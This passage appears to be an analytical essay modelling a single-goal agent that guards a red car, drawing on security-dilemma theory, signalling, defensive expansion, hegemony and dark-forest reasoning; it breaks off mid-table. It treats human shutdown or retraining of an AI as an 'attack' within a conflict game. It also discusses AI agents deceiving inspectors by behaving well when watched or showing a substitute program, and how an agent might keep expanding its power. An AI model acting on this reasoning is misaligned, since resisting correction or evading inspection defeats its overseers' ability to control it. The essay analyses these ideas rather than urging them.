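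Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma, whatever the balance between attack and defence, and that it almost always makes them compete. His theory is a form of structural realism, which explains how states behave mainly by the lack of any authority above them. If he is right, the favourable cases offer great powers little reassurance. Those cases may still apply to an agent with one car to guard, because it has far less to protect than a great power and far less that others might fear.

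### Whether satisfied agents can recognize one another

The political scientist Randall Schweller has questioned whether fear alone can cause war. If every state wanted only to keep what it had, and all of them knew it, none would have anything to fear. If the greedy states were known, the others would be in danger but would face no dilemma about how to treat them. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, trace Hobbes's three causes of war back to Thucydides, who called them greed, fear and honour. In those terms, Schweller is in effect arguing that fear depends on greed, because some state has to be greedy, or at least look greedy, before others are afraid.

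The arms-race model partly supports him. If µ is zero, so that nobody gains from arming alone, the players can all stay unarmed. But any µ above zero, however small, starts the spiral when costs are spread evenly. So expansionists must be possible for the spiral to start, but they can be rare, and a given pair of players may include none. A satisfied agent among strangers can rarely rule out expansionists.

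It is hard to know how to respond when some expansionists are real and others imagined. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, observes that the standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it by building up military strength and showing resolve. An insecure state is a harder case because of the security dilemma. The agent's extra guards might keep a greedy neighbour away, but they could provoke a frightened one into attacking.

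Andrew Kydd, another political scientist, is more hopeful that satisfied agents can recognize each other. In his 1997 model, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it, states are either greedy or seek only security. There is no range of increasingly nervous states, each arming because a more nervous one might, so security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. States can also reveal which kind they are by how much they arm early on.

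Such a signal works only if an expansionist would be reluctant to copy it. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that its neighbour is an expansionist who will attack, and a 60% chance that she is satisfied and will hold. She then destroys half her painting equipment in public. If a satisfied neighbour would do this 90% of the time and an expansionist only 20% of the time, the agent's estimate that she is an expansionist falls from 40% to about 13%, well below the line. If she only promises to be peaceful, and an expansionist would promise this as readily as a satisfied neighbour, the estimate stays at 40%.

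Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the disagreement about how often this works. Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, expect even harmless states to end up competing. Their opponents think a harmless state should always be able to find a signal that sacrifices enough to be believed but is still safe to send. In the example, the neighbour has to give up enough equipment to convince the agent, but keep enough to defend herself if the agent turns out to be the expansionist. A strong garage makes this easier, because she can give up her painting equipment without putting her own car at risk.

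Talk is less useless than it looks. Everyone wants the other side to stay unarmed, so one might expect everyone to say whatever sounds friendliest. But Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which free messages make an arms race unlikely, as long as very aggressive players are rare. It uses two messages, a friendly one and a hostile one:

- Players with low costs, who are very likely to build, send the friendly message so that others will stay unarmed.
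- Players with high costs, who are nearly everybody, send it sincerely and then don't build if the reply is friendly too.
- Players in between send the hostile message. They mainly want to match what the other side does, and the hostile message tells them what that will be. Two hostile messages lead to peace, and one of each leads both sides to build.

This works because the players between the harmless and the very aggressive would otherwise have spread the suspicion. Once they have identified themselves, a player who receives a friendly message knows that the sender is either harmless or very aggressive, and very aggressive senders are too rare to justify building weapons. The few who lie do succeed in deceiving the other side. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to comply. They also warn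 that talk, like the deals Fearon considered, stops helping if striking first brings a large advantage.

Even a perfect signal reveals only what the sender wants now. Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors, and that minds, values and opportunities change. If a satisfied neighbour has a 1% chance each year of becoming an expansionist, and the agent never checks again, the chance that she has become one passes one third in the forty-first year.

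This matters more to an agent that plans for centuries than it does to most states. The game gave mutual peace a value of 1, which assumes that the agent keeps its car for good if both hold today. Suppose the agent has only a 0.9 chance of keeping its car if both hold, because she may change later, while a successful attack would remove her for good. Its threshold for attacking then falls from one third to one fifth. If the long-run value of peace falls below 0.8, attacking is better whatever she does now, and no proof of her present good will can change that. A proof of good intentions helps most if the agent can renew it, as does a rival's promise to behave once it has grown strong.

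### What changes between AI agents

An AI agent is a program, so in principle others could inspect it to find its goal, which people can't do with one another. Bostrom considers an agent that may miss out on good deals because others can't trust it to keep its side of a bargain. It could adopt a new final goal of honouring its earlier commitments and let others verify the change. Agents that could change their goals easily and openly could enforce deals among themselves this way.

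He offers this as an exception to the rule that an agent has reason to keep its goals as they are. The exception looks worthwhile for the owner of the red car. It would lose the option of attacking later, but attacking a peaceful neighbour was already worse than peace. If the new goal convinces the neighbour that she is safe, it also removes her main reason to attack. Once the agent cares about keeping its word for its own sake, it has the usual reason to prevent anyone from changing that.

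It might be enough for one side to do this. Baliga and Sjöström note that suspicion can't spread if everyone knows one player's true preferences. If the neighbour can see that the agent would build weapons only in response to a serious threat, she has no reason to fear that it will arm out of nervousness. The agent knows this, so it needs to worry only about the small chance that she is an expansionist. A satisfied AI could therefore help keep the peace by making its own goals readable even when its rival's are not, though this would also show an expansionist exactly how much it will put up with.

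All this assumes that an inspector can find the goal. A programmer who wrote "keep the car red" into a planning program can point to the line, but a trained model's goals, as far as it has any, depend on billions of weights. The inspector has to infer them from the model's behaviour and from whatever researchers can make out inside it. The behaviour may mislead, because an expansionist has good reason to behave well during the inspection.

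Suppose the agent again starts with a 40% suspicion, and a satisfied AI would pass the inspection 99% of the time. If only 20% of expansionists would pass, a pass lowers the suspicion to about 12%. If 80% of them can deceive the inspector, a pass lowers it only to 35%, still just above the line. The inspection's value therefore depends much more on how often expansionists pass than on how often satisfied AIs do, and the expansionists' pass rate is also much harder to measure.

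When programs can be copied, inspection is easier but less conclusive. The agent could run a copy of its neighbour's program in thousands of simulated situations, including some where an attack seems certain to succeed, though a clever program might recognize the simulation. The agent also has to know that the program it tested is the one its neighbour will use, because the neighbour's owner could show it one copy and run an altered one elsewhere.

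If both agents knew that they ran the same program in mirror-image situations, they could expect to make the same choice. That would rule out the outcomes worth 0.8 and 0, leaving an easy choice between 1 if both hold and 0.4 if both attack. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good reason to hold, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. Small differences could also make their choices differ, for example if one agent learned about a weakness in the other's garage.

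Schelling's problem with alarms returns when rivals can act in seconds. An agent then has little time to tell a bomber from a seagull, so it must either accept a greater risk of surprise or respond to weaker evidence. If both sides respond to weaker evidence, their false alarms can set each other off before any person notices. But speed also allows much more frequent inspection. An agent that checks every minute has less reason to worry that a neighbour might change her goals in forty years, provided it can still defend itself against what she could do between checks.

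People and AI systems may be in a similar game, in which people can attack by shutting a system down or retraining it. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein model the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Rawls and Gauthier found in Hobbes. They propose giving AI systems some legal rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain from continued peace. In the hold-or-attack game, if trade raised the value of peace from 1 to 1.4, the line would move from one third to 60%. The agent with the red car would gain little from trade itself, since its chance of keeping the car can't exceed 1. But people who benefit from its work would have less reason to attack it, which would lower its estimate of p.

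It may be easier to check whether a state is racing to build superintelligence than to check what an AI intends. Some advocates of an agreement not to build superintelligence think each state would prefer that nobody raced and will race only if it expects others to, as in the hold-or-attack game. They argue that inspectors could recognize a superintelligence project because it would look very different from civilian uses of AI and would stand apart from the rest of the economy. In Jervis's terms, preparations for attack would then be distinguishable from defence. An AI that already runs in ordinary data centres would be much harder to check, because the computers that run its guards could also run an attack.

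## Where protection turns into expansion

An agent that chooses to defend its goal rather than strike still has to decide how much defence is enough. The owner of the red car can buy a lock, then the street outside, then the next street, and eventually the land where the painter would have built his workshops. If each purchase makes the car a little safer, an owner who cares only about the car may end up with as much land as one who wanted the whole country.

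### The home-planet argument

Bostrom considers an extreme case, a superintelligence that cares only about a small volume of space, such as its home planet. He argues that it would still have reason to harvest resources from the rest of the cosmos. It could use them to build computers that work out better uses of the small region, and to build "ever-more robust defenses" around it. A goal about a car's colour requires little calculation, so defence matters more here.

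Bostrom's argument depends on how little effort it would take to acquire extra resources. A von Neumann probe is a spaceship that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from whatever it finds, so an agent that can make one only has to build the first. He expects the effort needed to acquire further resources to keep falling, so the agent might go on adding safeguards indefinitely even if each one helped much less than the last.

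This assumes a good deal:

- The agent has mature technology, including probes that work.
- It is what Bostrom calls a singleton, meaning that it has no serious rivals and can set policy for the whole world alone.
- No intelligent life already occupies the places it expands into.
- The cost of the next addition keeps falling, for ever.

Bostrom limits the conclusion by noting that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily acquire and use resources, or for agents that compete with others of similar power. He adds that a superintelligence unsure whether powerful rivals exist faces strategic complications that nobody fully understands, and that these may seriously qualify the argument.

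These assumptions also fit awkwardly with the reasons for building defences. Rivals give the agent its best reason to protect itself, but expansion takes the fewest resources where there are none. A singleton in an apparently empty universe would be guarding against asteroids, its own machines and visitors it has never met. An agent surrounded by rivals has more to fear, but it can't assume that expanding to the next star system will take almost no resources.

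### How much protection is enough

"Indefinitely" could mean one extra guard every decade or a doubling every year. To tell these apart, suppose the agent keeps R units of protection, say guards, at a yearly cost of c each. It values the car at V, and with no guards the hazard rate would be h₀ a year. If every guard removes the same share of the remaining danger, the hazard is h₀·exp(−kR), where k measures how effective a guard is. The agent wants to minimize its expected yearly loss plus the guards' wages:

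V·h₀·exp(−kR) + cR

It should go on hiring until one more guard would prevent only as much loss as the guard costs, that is, until k·h₀·V·exp(−kR) = c. The best number of guards is therefore

R* = (1/k)·ln(k·h₀·V/c)

or none at all if even the first guard costs more than it saves. If c falls to a thousandth of its old value, R* rises by ln(1000)/k, or about 6.9/k. That is a fixed number of extra guards, however many the agent already had.

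Now suppose that protection works less well, so that doubling the guards only halves the hazard. The hazard is then h₀/R, and the same reasoning gives

R* = √(h₀·V/c)

A thousandfold fall in cost now multiplies the number of guards by about 32. The table compares the two cases for a car worth $1,000,000 to the agent, a hazard of 0.01 a year, and k = 0.5. At that value of k, each guard in the first case removes about 39% of the remaining danger.

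| Yearly cost of a guard | Best number if each removes a fixed share of the danger | Best number if doubling the guards halves the danger |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| $1 | 17 | 100 |
| $0.001 | 31 | 3,162 |
| $0.000001 | 45 | 100,000 |
| nothing | no limit | no limit |

The two agents begin with the same three guards. After the cost of a guard falls a billionfold, one has enough guards to fill a large household and the other has an army of 100,000. Both would spend less in total than they did at the start, since 100,000 guards at $0.000001 each cost ten cents, but people who live nearby care about the size of the army rather than its wage bill.

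Bostrom's argument holds in both cases if the cost keeps falling, but the agent expands far more in the second. Suppose the cost halves every ten years. In the first case the agent adds about 1.4 guards each decade, or roughly 139 in a thousand years. In the second it doubles its guards every twenty years, which multiplies them by about a quadrillion in a thousand years. So an agent with "steeply declining returns" might expand so little that hardly anyone would notice, or it might take everything, depending on how steeply the returns decline.

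Locks in a row and independent backup copies behave like the first case, because all of them have to fail before the protection does. Contests with other agents may be closer to the second. Economists often assume that a side's chance of losing a contest is its opponent's strength divided by the total strength of both. If the painter's strength is S and the agent's is R, the agent's chance of losing is S/(S + R), which is close to S/R once the agent is much stronger. If this is right, defending against rivals needs far more expansion than defending against accidents.

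Only the ratio of V to c appears in the formulas, so caring a thousand times more about the car has the same effect as paying a thousandth of the price. The owner of the red car has only one goal, so it has nothing but protection to spend its money on. If it has any money left over, it is in the bottom row of the table, where the price never gives it a reason to stop buying more.

### When expanding is itself dangerous

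Expansion can still stop if it creates danger. Suppose that each unit of protection adds a small new hazard m, perhaps because it annoys somebody or might malfunction. Even if the units are free, the agent should then stop at

R* = (1/k)·ln(k·h₀/m) in the first case, or R* = √(h₀/m) in the second.

Expansion eventually puts the car at more risk than it removes, and the point where this happens doesn't depend on how much the agent values the car. If each unit adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of losing the car, the agent should stop at about 12 units in the first case and about 32 in the second. Bostrom's assumptions put m, the risk added by each unit, close to zero, since an empty universe has nobody to provoke and he says little about probes that disobey. Most of the dispute about where protection ends is about how large m is.

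Protecting a border can lead to expansion. In *The "Turbulent Frontier" as a Factor in British Expansion*, Galbraith (1960) considers why the British Empire grew during the first three quarters of the nineteenth century, even though businessmen who prided themselves on sound economics increasingly dominated imperial policy and their leading thinkers regarded the empire as an expensive relic. He attributes the growth partly to disorder just beyond the empire's borders. This disorder tempted officials to take over the disorderly district, which gave them a new border with new disorder on the other side.

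The agent could fall into the same pattern. Once it has fenced the next street, it has new neighbours, and some of them may resent the fence. But a longer border isn't always harder to hold. If the agent doubles the radius of its land, the border doubles in length but the area quadruples, so there is less fence per acre. More importantly, a raid on the outer fence doesn't harm the car. An agent that remembers it bought the outer street to protect the car can give the street up when it becomes troublesome. The agent will keep expanding only if it starts to treat each new street as something to protect for its own sake, like the car.

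That is much more likely if somebody else is in charge of the street. In 1843 Charles Napier, a major general of the British East India Company, conquered Sind, in what is now Pakistan, without authorization. He had about three thousand men, and the territory was the size of New York State. He had decided its rulers were untrustworthy and a threat to the empire. Nicholas Anderson tells the story in *Inadvertent Expansion*, a book about conquests that governments did not order. The news infuriated officials in London, who would never have approved the plan in advance. They kept Sind anyway because, as the cabinet minister William Gladstone later recalled, "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it".

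Anderson examined 258 cases in which a great power gained territory between 1816 and 2014, and found that nearly one in four began as Napier's did, without authority from the capital. Such cases were significantly more common where the territory had no link to the global telegraph network, so the government couldn't easily monitor its people there, and significantly less common where keeping the territory risked serious trouble with another power. Russia kept Tashkent after a general took it on his own initiative, but in 1881 it gave up the Ili region, which it had occupied for nearly ten years, because it feared war with China.

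Governments keep such territory partly because they have already paid for it, because the public supports the soldiers, and because retreat looks humiliating. These reasons should not affect an agent that cares only about a car. But the agent's guards may not share its goal exactly. If it tells a guard to keep the outer street safe, the guard has a maintenance goal of its own and can conclude, much as Napier did, that it must secure the next street too.

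Self-copying probes are delegates too. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up with a goal that would eventually lead it to repaint the car. The chance that at least one goes wrong is about 0.1% with a thousand copies and about 63% with a million. The agent can check its copies, but checking gets harder with distance. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a singleton unsure of its future stability might avoid technologies that could threaten that stability or make a break-up worse. His example is a world government that declines to develop tools that would help rebels.

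Distance also weakens whoever has to cover it. The economist Kenneth Boulding called this the loss-of-strength gradient, and *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering, 2012) quotes his summary, "the further, the weaker". A state is strongest at home, and its sphere of influence is the area where it is still stronger than anyone else.

Suppose the agent has a strength of 100 at its garage, a neighbour 80 kilometres away has a strength of 60 at home, and each loses one point per kilometre travelled. They are equally strong 60 kilometres from the garage, with 40 points each, so the agent has the advantage up to there and the neighbour beyond. The agent would reach the neighbour's home with only 20 points against her 60. If better roads cut both sides' losses to half a point per kilometre, the agent would arrive with 60 points and match her strength there. With still better roads, she would be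 the weaker side even at home. In Boulding's terms, a state in that position is not unconditionally viable.

The gradient can stop a satisfied agent from expanding, but cheaper transport moves the stopping point outward, and the agent can build a base halfway and start again from there. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends Boulding's idea with a model and an experiment. People were more likely to end up with exclusive territories when the fixed cost of entering a conflict was higher. Boulding's idea is hard to measure for real states, and he later decided that constructing a single measure of power was "virtually impossible". However, Pickering compared ten ways of measuring distance between states from 1946 on and concludes that distance is still important in explaining conflict.

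Self-copying probes largely avoid Boulding's gradient because each one rebuilds its strength from local materials when it arrives. But the agent's control over them fades with distance, which is Napier's problem.

### How much power safety requires

The danger scholars of international relations have discussed most is that a growing state frightens others into opposing it. Their best-known dispute is about states that want only to survive, so it is close to the question about the car.

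On one side, Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the first concern of states is to maintain their positions, not to maximize power. He later explained in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1989) that a weak state may invite an attack that greater strength would have deterred, while a very strong one may cause others to arm and combine against it. Sensible leaders therefore try to have "an appropriate amount" of power. In the terms used above, m is large, so R* is modest.

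Mearsheimer (2009) concludes in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz's theory is better at explaining how states should behave than how they actually behave. He points out that Waltz did not assume that states are rational. Waltz thought that they often overreach and that other states then punish them for it. Napoleonic France, Imperial and Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan all tried to dominate their regions, which a state following Waltz's advice would not have done.

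Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that the safest state is the most powerful one, so great powers seek hegemony, in which one state dominates all the others. He thinks dominating the whole world is nearly impossible because armies have great difficulty crossing oceans against a strong defender. States therefore aim to dominate their own region and to stop other states from dominating theirs.

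His reason, as Gowan explains it in *A Calculus of Power*, is that no state can know how large an advantage over its neighbours would allow it to relax, or how strong a rival will be in ten or twenty years. It therefore has "no resting-place". The owner of the car has the same worry. Seventeen guards may be enough to stop today's painter, but the agent can't be sure they would stop the painter of 2060, so it hires a few extra.

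Uncertainty alone doesn't justify hiring without limit. In *Mearsheimer's World* (2002), a long review of Mearsheimer's book, the political scientist Glenn Snyder finds it puzzling that Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree so much, because Waltz would accept nearly all of Mearsheimer's assumptions. He suggests that they really differ over how much states value security. Both could agree that a state should seek more security only while the extra safety is worth more than what it gives up. Waltz's states are "satisficers" that stop early, while Mearsheimer's are "maximizers". Snyder also notes that Mearsheimer seems to deny that returns diminish at all, since he expects a state with a marked advantage to behave more aggressively.

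That would make sense if danger first rises with a state's size, as others become alarmed, and then falls steeply once nobody is left who could resist. A state that stops in the middle would then be worse off than one that stays small or one that expands until nobody can resist it. The stopping formulas can't show this, because in them every unit adds the same small danger. The state would have to decide whether the safety it might reach is worth the risk of passing through the most dangerous sizes.

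Historically, bids for hegemony look like a terrible gamble. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, notes that four of the five bids Mearsheimer cites failed, and that those failures usually ended in the destruction of the state that made the bid. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were exceptionally weak. Slenzok argues that a hegemon may be very safe, but that trying to become one is very dangerous. Mearsheimer replies to this kind of objection that the losers took a calculated risk and came close, and that balancing coalitions are hard to form.

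A very patient agent could still rationally take such odds. Suppose an ordinary power faces a hazard of 0.01 a year and a hegemon faces 0.001, a failed bid for hegemony means losing everything, and each year of survival counts for 1 before discounting. With a discount rate of 0.05, staying ordinary is worth 16.7 and being a hegemon 19.6, so the bid needs an 85% chance of success. With a discount rate of 0.0001, the values are 99 and 909, and the bid needs only an 11% chance, so a one-in-five chance would justify trying.

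That result depends heavily on the ordinary hazard. If it is 0.002 instead of 0.01, even the patient agent needs about a 52% chance of success. The calculation also assumes that a hegemon's hazard stays at 0.001 for ever, with no new rivals overseas and no disloyal generals. Slenzok argues that great powers have strong defences by definition, which is a reason to doubt that the gains are worth the risk. On the evidence Slenzok cites, Waltz gives states the better advice. Slenzok thinks that Mearsheimer's theory implicitly assumes survival is an absolute goal, which is implausible for governments that also want many other things. The assumption is true by construction for an agent with a single goal, such as the one with the red car, so Mearsheimer may describe that agent better than he describes states.

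Mearsheimer's theory also contains more limits than its reputation implies. Snyder points out that, under the theory, great powers expand only when they see an opportunity and the benefits clearly outweigh the risks and losses. Otherwise they wait. He also thinks Mearsheimer neglects alliances, which can provide the same safety with fewer resources. Similarly, the owner of the car doesn't need to own the next street if the people who live there will phone when they see a man with a paint tin. Allies can change their minds, but relying on guards carries the same risk.

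### Telling defensive expansion from the open-ended kind

Defensive expansion means taking territory or resources for safety rather than for their own sake. To outsiders, it can look like greed. Snyder writes that the behaviour of Mearsheimer's states "may be virtually indistinguishable from pure aggrandizement" even if they want only security. Seizing land takes something from others, while an arms build-up only prepares to do so, so neighbours reasonably expect further seizures.

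An observer can still look for differences, most obviously whether expansion stops when the threat ends. In the formulas, a satisfied agent's holdings depend on h₀, so when guards cost $1 and the danger falls to a tenth of its earlier level, the best number of guards drops from 17 to about 12 in the first case and from 100 to about 32 in the second. An expansionist has no reason to shrink, but a satisfied agent may not shrink either if its guards cost nothing to keep, so it is safer to check whether it acquires anything new.

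A state may also stop expanding because it is blocked. Germany expanded little between 1871 and 1900, and Mearsheimer explains that further expansion would have started a war that Germany would have lost. Snyder objects that if every quiet state counts as an aggressor waiting for its chance, no evidence could count against the theory. The informative cases are states that could have expanded easily and had nothing to fear, but did not expand.

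Another difference is between denying something to a rival and acquiring it. The car's owner needs the painter not to control the bridge on the road to the garage, but doesn't need to control the bridge itself. It should be content if a neutral neighbour holds the bridge or if nobody does. Mearsheimer's hegemons behave this way abroad, where they try to keep at least two great powers in the next region so that these will watch each other. The distinction is less clear nearer home. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, whom Anderson quotes, finds "strong incentives" for states to take over the buffer states between themselves and their opponents, because each fears that the other will do so first. A state in this position acquires territory in order to deny it to its opponent.

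The most direct test is to offer a reliable guarantee of safety, because a security motive disappears along with the danger, whereas an expansionist would accept the guarantee and keep expanding. But completely reliable guarantees hardly exist, and an agent that refuses an imperfect one may be greedy or may just not believe it. An observer can learn more from partial offers, because a frightened agent should want less as the guarantee gets better, even if it never gives up everything.

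Historians have argued for over a century about whether Rome expanded out of fear. Theodor Mommsen, Tenney Frank and Maurice Holleaux held versions of the older view that the Romans came to rule the Mediterranean largely by fighting neighbours they feared, and that each victory brought them new neighbours to fear. In 1979 William Harris attacked this idea of "defensive imperialism". He stressed that the Romans of the middle Republic went to war almost every year, that their nobles needed victories to win office and fame, and that conquest brought in land, plunder and slaves. Critics answered that he underrated fear. Arthur Eckstein later argued that Rome's rivals were about as warlike as Rome, so its aggression doesn't explain why Rome, rather than one of them, gained an empire.

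The tests give mixed results. Rome was at war almost constantly, which suggests that it didn't stop when a threat ended, although with so many armed neighbours it may seldom have been free of threats. The Romans sometimes only denied territory to rivals and sometimes took it for themselves. After defeating Macedon, they withdrew their armies from Greece in 194 BC and annexed nothing there for decades. But they kept Sicily, Sardinia and much of Spain, which were profitable.

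The clearest evidence comes from the last war with Carthage. In 149 BC the Carthaginians handed over hostages and then their weapons. Rome then demanded that they abandon their city and move inland. When they refused, Rome besieged the city and destroyed it three years later. That doesn't look like the conduct of a state that a guarantee would satisfy. A defender of Rome could reply that a disarmed city can rearm, that Carthage had recovered from defeat before, and that people in Rome still remembered Hannibal. On balance, Harris seems to have the stronger argument about motives in general, because fear doesn't explain why victory was so useful to a Roman nobleman's career. But many Romans were probably sincere about their fear, which can coexist with greed in the same agent.

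A single-goal agent would be easier to classify in one respect, because it has no career to advance and no use for glory. It would be harder to classify in another, because with good enough technology it could turn almost any matter or energy into defences. Even a gold mine far from any road could pay for guards, so nothing the agent takes would prove that it wants more than safety.

### Whether the difference matters to those in its path

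It makes little difference at first to a family in the next street whether the agent wants their house for its own sake or as a place to put a guard. Anderson makes a similar point about conquests that no government intended, which he finds no more humane than deliberate ones. Anger in London over the conquest of Sind, for example, did not make the people there any better off.

A defensive motive may even be worse for some people than an expansionist one. An expansionist agent that wants workshops might have a use for the residents as painters or customers. A defensive agent is more likely to see them as people who could one day open the garage, and it gains nothing from their staying.

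The agent's motive can determine whether people further away are safe. Someone whose house is the fiftieth from the garage is safe from an agent that stops at 17 units but not from one that stops at 100, and nobody is safe from an agent that never stops. How much the agent wants the last house it takes also matters. When a satisfied agent stops where the formulas recommend, the last unit is worth only what it costs. In the example with 100 guards at $1 each, the hundredth guard prevents about a dollar of expected loss a year. An expansionist that wants houses for their own sake may value the hundredth house as much as the first.

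People on the edge of a satisfied agent's territory can therefore sometimes keep it out by making expansion slightly more expensive. If they charge rent or go to court, and this costs the agent an extra dollar a year per guard, the best number of guards falls from 100 to about 71. The agent also stops at about 71 if it has a small scruple about taking houses, so that each extra one bothers it as much as losing a dollar would.

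Threats work in the opposite direction. If the neighbours frighten the agent so much that h₀ doubles, the best number rises from 100 to about 141. They do better to inconvenience the agent than to threaten it, but they can do so only while it faces courts, rents or scruples of some kind. If the agent pays nothing for guards and can't be inconvenienced, the neighbours have to rely on the risks that its own expansion creates, which may not appear until it has expanded past their street.

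## Threats from very far away

Suppose the owner of the red car has dealt with every painter on Earth and now worries about painters in other galaxies. On the If Anyone Builds It page, Soares and Yudkowsky treat the possibility of aliens arriving millions of years from now as reason enough to want the universe's resources. The owner has never seen an alien and doesn't know whether any exist. It could attack any it finds, occupy the space where they might otherwise grow, or fortify one place.

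### How soon aliens might arrive

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models civilizations that spread at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy, and give it up only to one another. It estimates the model's three unknowns from things people can observe.

- **How the chance of advanced life rises with time.** If evolution has to pass n very unlikely steps, the chance that it has done so by time t grows as tⁿ. Earth's history suggests that n is around 6, though anything from 3 to 12 is plausible.
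- **How often such civilizations begin.** They treat humanity's present date as a typical starting date.
- **How fast they spread.** Slow expansion would fill the sky with large altered regions, and nobody sees any. At close to light speed, the frontier arrives soon after the first light from it, so few observers get to see it coming. They infer a speed of more than half that of light.

By these estimates, expanding civilizations already hold 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The table shows how long it would take a civilization starting from Earth to meet another in two of the scenarios.

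| Chance of having met another civilization | At half light speed, n = 6 | At three quarters of light speed, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

"Millions of years from now" is therefore possible but early. The table also assumes that both sides expand and meet in between. If the agent stays at home, the aliens have to cover the whole distance, which takes slightly more than twice as long by the model's formula.

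Hanson and colleagues say their model is plausibly over-simplified, and its main evidence is that the sky looks untouched. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) objects that this rules out only visible expansion. Machines that spread quietly could be much closer. Hanson and colleagues accept that they can't estimate the speed of an expansion if the changes it makes are subtle.

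For aliens to matter, the car also has to last until they come. In the slower scenario, an agent that stays at home faces a 1% chance of visitors within about 38 million years. To have an even chance of keeping the car red that long, it must keep the yearly risk from everything else below about one in 55 million. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about 1.1 billion years, so the agent may well have to move the car before it has to defend it from anyone.

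### What distance does to an attack

A defender gets some warning of a distant attack, but less the faster the attack travels. An object launched from D light years away at a fraction v of light speed takes D/v years to arrive, while the light from its launch takes D years. A defender who sees the launch therefore has D(1/v − 1) years to prepare, or no time if the attack is a laser beam. From the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, the warning is about 278,000 years at 90% of light speed and 25,000 years at 99%. From a star 100 light years away, it is only about one year at 99%.

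If an attacker in Andromeda fires a laser, any retaliation will reach the attacker at least five million years later. The threat of retaliation can therefore deter only an attacker that cares about what happens to it that far in the future.

The attacker also needs to know where to aim. From Andromeda, it sees the garage as it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If the car drifts at one kilometre per second over those 5 million years, in a direction the attacker can't predict, the car could be up to 17 light years from its expected position.

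Because the universe is expanding, most possible attackers can never reach the car. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate how far a probe launched today could travel before the galaxies ahead recede too fast to catch. At 99% of light speed, it could reach any of about 4.1 billion galaxies, or 2.4% of the bright galaxies in the observable universe. At half light speed, the share is below 0.1%. The same limits apply to aliens who set out for the car today.

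These limits tighten with time. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for the universe's expansion, the distance light can still cover will eventually halve about every 11 billion years. Gravity will keep Andromeda and a few other nearby galaxies within reach, but the danger from aliens farther away will fall towards zero fast enough that its total over all time is finite. So distant aliens, unlike a constant hazard, don't make it impossible for the car to stay red for ever.

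### Striking first in a dark forest

The science fiction writer Liu Cixin compared the universe to a dark forest in which every civilization is a silent hunter that shoots any other it finds. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) sets out the two premises behind this comparison: no civilization can be sure of another's intentions, and any civilization, however backward, might suddenly leap ahead in technology.

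Naudé illustrates the conclusion with a game. An alien civilization that has discovered Earth can strike or do nothing, and if it does nothing, Earth can strike. Whoever strikes gains and the other is destroyed. If neither strikes, both get zero. Earth would strike if it got the chance, so the aliens strike first.

The game's payoffs guarantee this result. In terms of the earlier test for striking first, the game assumes that the other side will certainly attack, that no defence works, and that a strike always succeeds and creates no new danger. Naudé himself mentions one such danger, that a strike might reveal the attacker's position to somebody else.

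Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* defends a version of the dark forest that starts from self-preservation alone, so it fits a satisfied agent well. He points out that a civilization that expects to live for an extremely long time might treat a risk a million years away much as people treat one a century away. To show that security officials act on slight risks, he cites US Vice President Dick Cheney, who said in 2001 that the government had to treat a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon as a certainty in its response.

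Cheney's rule, which treats a 1% chance as a certainty, can lead an agent to strike when restraint is safer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a distant civilization will ever attack, and a 90% chance that the agent's defences would hold if it did. If the agent leaves the civilization alone, it has a 0.1% chance of losing its car. Suppose also that a strike has a 10% chance of failing, and that the agent would lose its car in half of those failures. Striking then carries a 5% chance of losing the car, fifty times the risk of restraint. Under Cheney's rule, the agent treats the attack as certain, so it puts the risk of restraint at 10% and strikes.

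The case for striking is strongest against a civilization that still lives on one planet, as humanity does, because the attacker knows where the planet will be and the strike is very likely to succeed. But life on Earth has been detectable for far longer than there have been people, and nobody has destroyed it. 80,000 Hours' *War in space*, a 2026 video presented by Rob Wiblin, takes this as good evidence that no hostile civilization with the power of a whole galaxy is nearby. Lane's alternative explanation is that the watchers wait because they find a living planet informative. An agent that cares only about a car would not have that reason to wait.

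None of this helps against aliens the agent hasn't found. The agent can't attack a civilization that doesn't exist yet, and the aliens in Soares and Yudkowsky's claim are roughly like that. The agent can only search for such aliens or take over the places where they might appear.

### Taking space to keep others out

Miller and Felton, whom Naudé quotes, argue that colonizing the neighbourhood "might be a prudent means of self-defense" even for a peaceful species with no wish to expand, because evolution could produce a conquering race on some distant planet. Armstrong and Sandberg go further, imagining civilizations that would each be happy to leave the universe empty but can't risk someone else taking it. Each knows that the others reason the same way, so they conclude that it is always safest to take the universe first, even if only to fill it with unobtrusive police probes.

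Their calculations suggest that this would take surprisingly little effort. Each probe would carry a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams. Automated factories would take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn half of it into mirrors around the Sun. The mirrors would power fixed launchers, so the probes would need fuel only for braking. The table gives the requirements for reaching every galaxy within range.

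| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in range | Time to collect the energy from the Sun | The same with a 500-tonne payload |
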